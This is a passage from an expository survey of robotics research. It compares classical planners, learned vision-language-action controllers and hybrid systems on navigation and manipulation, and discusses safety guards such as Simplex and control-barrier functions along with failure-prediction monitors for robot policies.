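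He et al. conclude that the right learned controller can beat classical methods in robustness, generalization and ease of deployment. Their evidence supports only the claim about ease of deployment. The classical system used a different arm on a different board, and they give no success rate for it. The learned robot worked with every neighbouring port empty, unlike in a typical data centre. Collecting about 300 demonstrations does seem to take less work than reprogramming every stage, although part of the work on the classical system was labelling thousands of images for its own learned vision.

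The second robot isn't purely learned either. A hand-written program decides when each phase is over, and it counts the insertion as finished once the gripper has stayed open for a set time. That check can't distinguish a fully seated connector from one that is about to fall out, so in a working data centre the hand-written program could cause a failure that goes unreported.

### Finding a couch in six homes

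*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three programs on the same wheeled robot and the same task. Each program made 60 attempts to find an object, such as a couch or a potted plant, across six homes the robot had never seen. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the object after no more than 20 collisions.

| Program | How it chooses where to go | Simulation | Real homes |
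|---|---|---|---|
| classical | builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area | 78% | 80% |
| modular | builds the same map, and a network picks a likely place for the object | 81% | 90% |
| end-to-end | one network turns images into movements | 77% | 23% |

The last row combines results from two different networks. The first scored 77% in simulation but failed all ten attempts in a real home, so Gervet and colleagues took another version to all six homes. That version scored 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes, which is still a large drop.

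The end-to-end networks had learned from simulated images, and real rooms look different. The classical and modular programs also began with camera images, but the part that chose where to go received only a map with the recognized objects marked. A map of a simulated flat looks much like a map of a real one, so using the map as an intermediate step protected the learned part of the modular program from a distribution shift. This is a good argument for combining the two approaches.

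The difference between 90% and 80% is six attempts out of 60, which could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that learning where to search helps. It also doesn't test hand-written perception, because the classical program used the same learned object recognition as the modular one. Most of the modular program's errors came from the depth sensor, which gave false readings from mirrors and television screens, much as Brooks's sonar had from angled surfaces. The 23% result is mainly of historical interest, because developers train today's vision-language-action models largely on real images.

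### A planner against a vision-language-action model

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison. Its planning system takes a single stereo picture of a table. Neural networks estimate depth, outline the objects and suggest grasps, and a language model that accepts images turns the instruction into a goal such as On(crackers, tray). A planner with hand-written actions for picking and placing then searches for a sequence that achieves the goal, including moving a drinks can out of the way if necessary. The arm carries out the whole plan without taking another picture. The paper compares this system with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 further trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. π0.5-DROID keeps using new camera images as it moves.

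| Kind of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| one object, nothing else on the table | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| irrelevant objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| instruction needs interpreting ("the largest toy") | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| all | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP outperformed π0.5-DROID by more in its designers' own trials than in those run by a separate team. On the designers' robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 9. The separate team, whose members are also co-authors, used a second robot at the University of Pennsylvania, where TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 27. The designers may have picked scenes that suit a planner, so the smaller gap of 20 percentage points is probably the better estimate.

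By default, TiPToP represents each object as a solid shape without hollows, so it models a banana as a thick wedge. Because of this, it failed all ten times to put a banana in a bin in simulation, while π0.5-DROID succeeded nine times. TiPToP also can't recover from a slip. If an object falls out of the gripper, the arm carries out the rest of the plan without it, as Shakey's first version would have done in 1969. SRI fixed that problem two years later with PLANEX, and Shen and colleagues intend to add a similar check to TiPToP, so their results understate what a planner can do.

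In a separate set of 173 trials, all 55 failures were traced to a cause. Bad grasps caused 31, wrong shapes 13, and language model mistakes 6. In the other 5, the planner didn't find a plan in time, so the search through hand-written actions was the least common cause of failure. The failures of π0.5-DROID can't be broken down this way because it has no separate parts.

On the simulated household pick-and-place tasks of MolmoSpaces, TiPToP succeeded 46.1% of the time and π0.5-DROID 13.6%, but a network trained on data from the same family of simulations reached 60.1%. TiPToP's planner used no robot data, so it did not have the advantage of training on similar data, which the network could lose in a new setting.

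Planners do best when the rules of a task are complete. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language-action models with a system that combines symbolic rules and learning. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The combined system succeeded 95% of the time and the standard models 34%, according to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*. On a harder version that neither had seen in training, the rates were 78% and zero. However, all the rules of this puzzle fit in a few lines, which is not true of a kitchen.

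### Symbolic models written by AI

TiPToP uses hand-written actions. *PDDL-ART* describes a way to generate the whole symbolic model from one demonstration using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

1. People supply the demonstration, recorded as images and as positions of the gripper and objects. They also supply a short description of the task, a list of the objects and the names of the available actions.
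2. The vision-language model writes everything else: object types, predicates, each action's preconditions and effects, the starting state and the goal.
3. A parser checks the grammar, and a planner checks that a plan exists and isn't empty. The vision-language model then compares the starting state with the first image, and the plan with the task description.
4. A simulated robot carries out the plan. The software matches each action to the most similar stretch of the demonstration, and the vision-language model checks whether the preconditions and effects hold in both. It corrects the symbolic model where they don't.

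On six simulated tasks, such as changing an engine's oil filter, the resulting plans matched the demonstrated task in 93.3% of 60 runs. When the same vision-language model, GPT-5.5, reasoned step by step and wrote the list of actions directly, its plans matched in 78.3% of runs. The difference is nine runs, eight of which come from the filter-change and oil-change tasks. The first drafts of the symbolic model gave a correct plan in 55% of runs, and the checks in step 3 raised this to 76.7%. The symbolic model was therefore no better than direct planning until a robot had tried it out.

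The oil cap example shows that a vision-language model can add a predicate that nobody supplied. The cap is screwed on before the job and again afterwards. If the world model has only the predicate "fastened", the goal is already true at the start and the planner returns an empty plan. To represent the task, the vision-language model has to invent another predicate, such as "opened once".

This does not solve the problem of missing categories in general. People still supply the list of objects and the names of the actions, and the symbolic model contains only what the demonstration called for. If nobody spilled oil during the demonstration, the model has no term for a slippery floor. The model also assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant and that each action always has the same result. Its gaps therefore depend on what a demonstrator happened to show rather than on what an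 engineer remembered to write down. The practical gain is speed, because repairing a known gap may take one new demonstration instead of an expert's time, though a person or a monitor still has to notice the gap first.

Another method lets the robot find gaps in its world model by trial. In *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes the preconditions and effects of each action, the robot tries a plan, and if the plan fails, the language model suggests why. The software keeps a confidence score for every proposed condition. If the language model proposes the opposite of a condition scored as certain, the score drops to 0.66, and a few more contradictions all but remove the condition from the world model.

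In ALFRED, a simulated household, this method completed 74% of tasks. Claude 3.7, a language model from early 2025, completed 37% by planning directly, and the best earlier system completed 60%. When a language model wrote the rules in one pass without testing them, the rules scored 71 to 76% on a standard measure of similarity to the correct rules, but the robot completed no tasks. One wrong precondition can block every plan, so a model that is three-quarters right may be useless. This failure is fairly safe, since a robot without a plan doesn't move.

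Learning by trial is less safe, because the software discovers many preconditions by violating them. A household robot might turn over a full mug before it learns that the mug must be empty. Zhu and colleagues also tested a real arm that stacked blocks, where mistakes do little harm. The software learned all the rules in about nine steps but met only two-thirds of its goals, because the arm sometimes fumbled the blocks even when the rules were right.

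### After a failed action

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often vision-language models choose a different action after one fails in two simulated households, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. Given an image, the models chose one action at a time, such as "grab wineglass". If the action was impossible, they received a message saying so and asking for a different one.

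| Model | Household | Repeats the failed request | Completes the task despite a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | VirtualHome | 74.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | VirtualHome | 8.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| RoboBrain 2.0, 32 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 84.3% | 7.2% |

Model size helps, since the larger Qwen model rarely repeated an action immediately, but it still got stuck in a loop in 42.5% of ALFWorld tasks, for instance by alternating between two actions. RoboBrain, a model trained specifically for robots, repeated itself most. Repetition only wastes time in a simulator, but a real gripper that keeps closing on a cracked glass is making a wrong recovery.

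Albinhassan and colleagues built a different kind of agent, which first explores and records the relevant facts. A language model then searches for a plan, and a hand-written PDDL model blocks every action whose preconditions don't hold. This agent completed between 90% and 99.5% of tasks, depending on the household and the size of the language model. It attempts fewer impossible actions, but it is no better at recovering, because it carries out its final plan without any feedback.

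The comparison favours this agent because its planner received each goal in symbolic form, and because its written rules could match the simulated world almost perfectly, since a simulator is itself a set of rules. A stronger general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 91% of VirtualHome tasks without a planner, but only about half of ALFWorld tasks. When the planning agent failed, it had usually overlooked something, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. If a real cupboard door jammed halfway through a plan, the agent would continue as though the door had opened.

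### Guards around a learned controller

Shen and colleagues suggest using learned controllers as skills inside a planner, to combine quick reactions with multi-step reasoning. The planner would need preconditions for each skill. The robot at Analog Devices gripped the connector only when a red block was in the background, a precondition no engineer would have thought to specify.

A guard avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. One design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha called Simplex, adds a simple backup controller that does one thing, such as stopping the robot. Engineers prove that the backup succeeds from a certain set of states. At every check, a switch calculates whether the robot could be outside that set by the next check, and if so, it hands control to the backup immediately. The proof covers the backup and the switch, so it holds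 however badly the learned controller performs.

The other common design computes a boundary that the robot may not cross. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive in the permitted region and zero at its edge. The guard then changes the learned controller's commands as little as it can while making sure that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant. The robot may approach the edge, but only more and more slowly. Suppose a slow robot must stay half a metre from a wall, so that $h$ is its distance minus 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At 2.5 metres from the wall it may approach at up to 2 m/s, and at 1 metre only at 0.5 m/s.

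Both designs need to know how the machine responds to commands, so each contains a small hand-specified world model. Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 7 m/s, about 25 km/h, towards a person who is standing still. The guard starts braking when the distance to the person falls to

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ a delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes act, $a$ the deceleration and $m$ a margin of half a metre. On dry ground the vehicle can brake at 7 m/s², so the guard waits until the person is 1.4 + 3.5 + 0.5 = 5.4 metres away.

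Now suppose the ground is wet and the tyres can manage only 3.5 m/s². Stopping takes 1.4 + 7.0 = 8.4 metres, even without the margin. The guard brakes at 5.4 metres as before, and the vehicle covers 1.4 metres before the brakes act. After the remaining 4 metres, its speed is

$$\sqrt{7^2 - 2 \times 3.5 \times 4} \approx 4.6 \text{ m/s}.$$

The robot hits the person at about two-thirds of its original speed. The guard has worked as its designers proved it would, but their assumption about the ground was false.

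Monitoring the brakes doesn't solve this, because the guard could detect that the vehicle is slowing at half the expected rate only after braking has started, which is 3 metres too late. Testing the brakes gently further back wouldn't help much, because the tyres can provide 2 m/s² of deceleration on both surfaces.

Engineers can instead have the guard assume wet ground all the time. Keeping the stopping distance at 5.4 metres would then limit the vehicle to 5.2 m/s. Losing a quarter of the speed seems reasonable near people. But assuming ice, with a deceleration of perhaps 1 m/s², would lower the limit to 2.9 m/s, which few operators would accept in summer.

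A learned controller that has practised on many surfaces might slow down when the road looks wet, and the guard would not prevent this, since a guard of this kind only ever restrains the vehicle. This is an advantage of the combination, but safety on wet ground then depends on the learned controller, and the engineers added the guard because they did not want to rely on that controller.

### Signals that come before a failure

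A guard could switch to more cautious assumptions if it received a signal that conditions were unfamiliar. An ordinary vision-language-action model makes no predictions that a monitor like HYDRA's could check, so researchers have looked for warning signs inside the network.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success from 57% to 17% on five simulated tasks. They trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the steps just before a failure from earlier ones, using the activity of one layer of the network. Given one step of each kind, the classifier gave the pre-failure step the higher failure score 97.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A more obvious signal, how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image was slightly shifted,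 did no better than guessing.

The 97.2% figure is less useful than it looks. The test reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed from the classifier's training, so the classifier may partly have recognized familiar scenes. When the camera image was displaced instead of covered, the figure fell to 68.9%. At Mahato and Ren's chosen alarm threshold, the classifier also raised 3.3 warnings per attempt when the image was normal. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43% of its ordinary attempts. Even so, a robot that stopped or called for help at every warning would do so more than 300 times in 100 errands, which is too often for the alarm to be practical.

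Other monitors track the controller's behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one that checks whether successive plans agree and whether the task is progressing. It needs no recordings of failures, which is a considerable advantage because nobody wants to collect dangerous ones. Engineers can set the alarm's threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of errors. But Mahato and Ren point out that the limit may not hold when conditions differ from those in the recordings used to set the threshold, and an alarm for unfamiliar conditions has to work in that situation.

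The most common signal is a model's own uncertainty, and it can be a poor guide to danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that crosses a room with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. A planner uses a learned world model to imagine 50 possible series of movements and picks the one with the lowest cost,

$$C = d_{\text{goal}} + \lambda R,$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the remaining distance to the goal, $R$ a measure of risk and $\lambda$ its weight. The table shows how often the robot crashed with different measures of risk.

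| Measure of risk | No weight | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| disagreement among several learned world models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| collision predictor trained on past crashes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| time until a collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| shortest distance measured by laser | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Each figure comes from 200 runs, so chance might explain the rise from 26% to 34%, but the uncertainty penalty clearly didn't help. World models disagree where the next state is hard to predict, for example where an obstacle may be hidden. They can agree closely when a robot is heading straight for a wall, because the next state is easy to predict. Wang found almost no correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision, so a planner that avoids uncertainty may choose a predictable route right beside an obstacle.

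This was an easy test for the laser distance, because a simulated collision is by definition a distance of zero and the simulated laser never misses an obstacle. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot can't see everything and collisions are abrupt, and warns that too heavy a penalty keeps the robot from reaching its goal. The measured distance still looks like the better starting point for a guard, since it measures how close the robot is to a collision.
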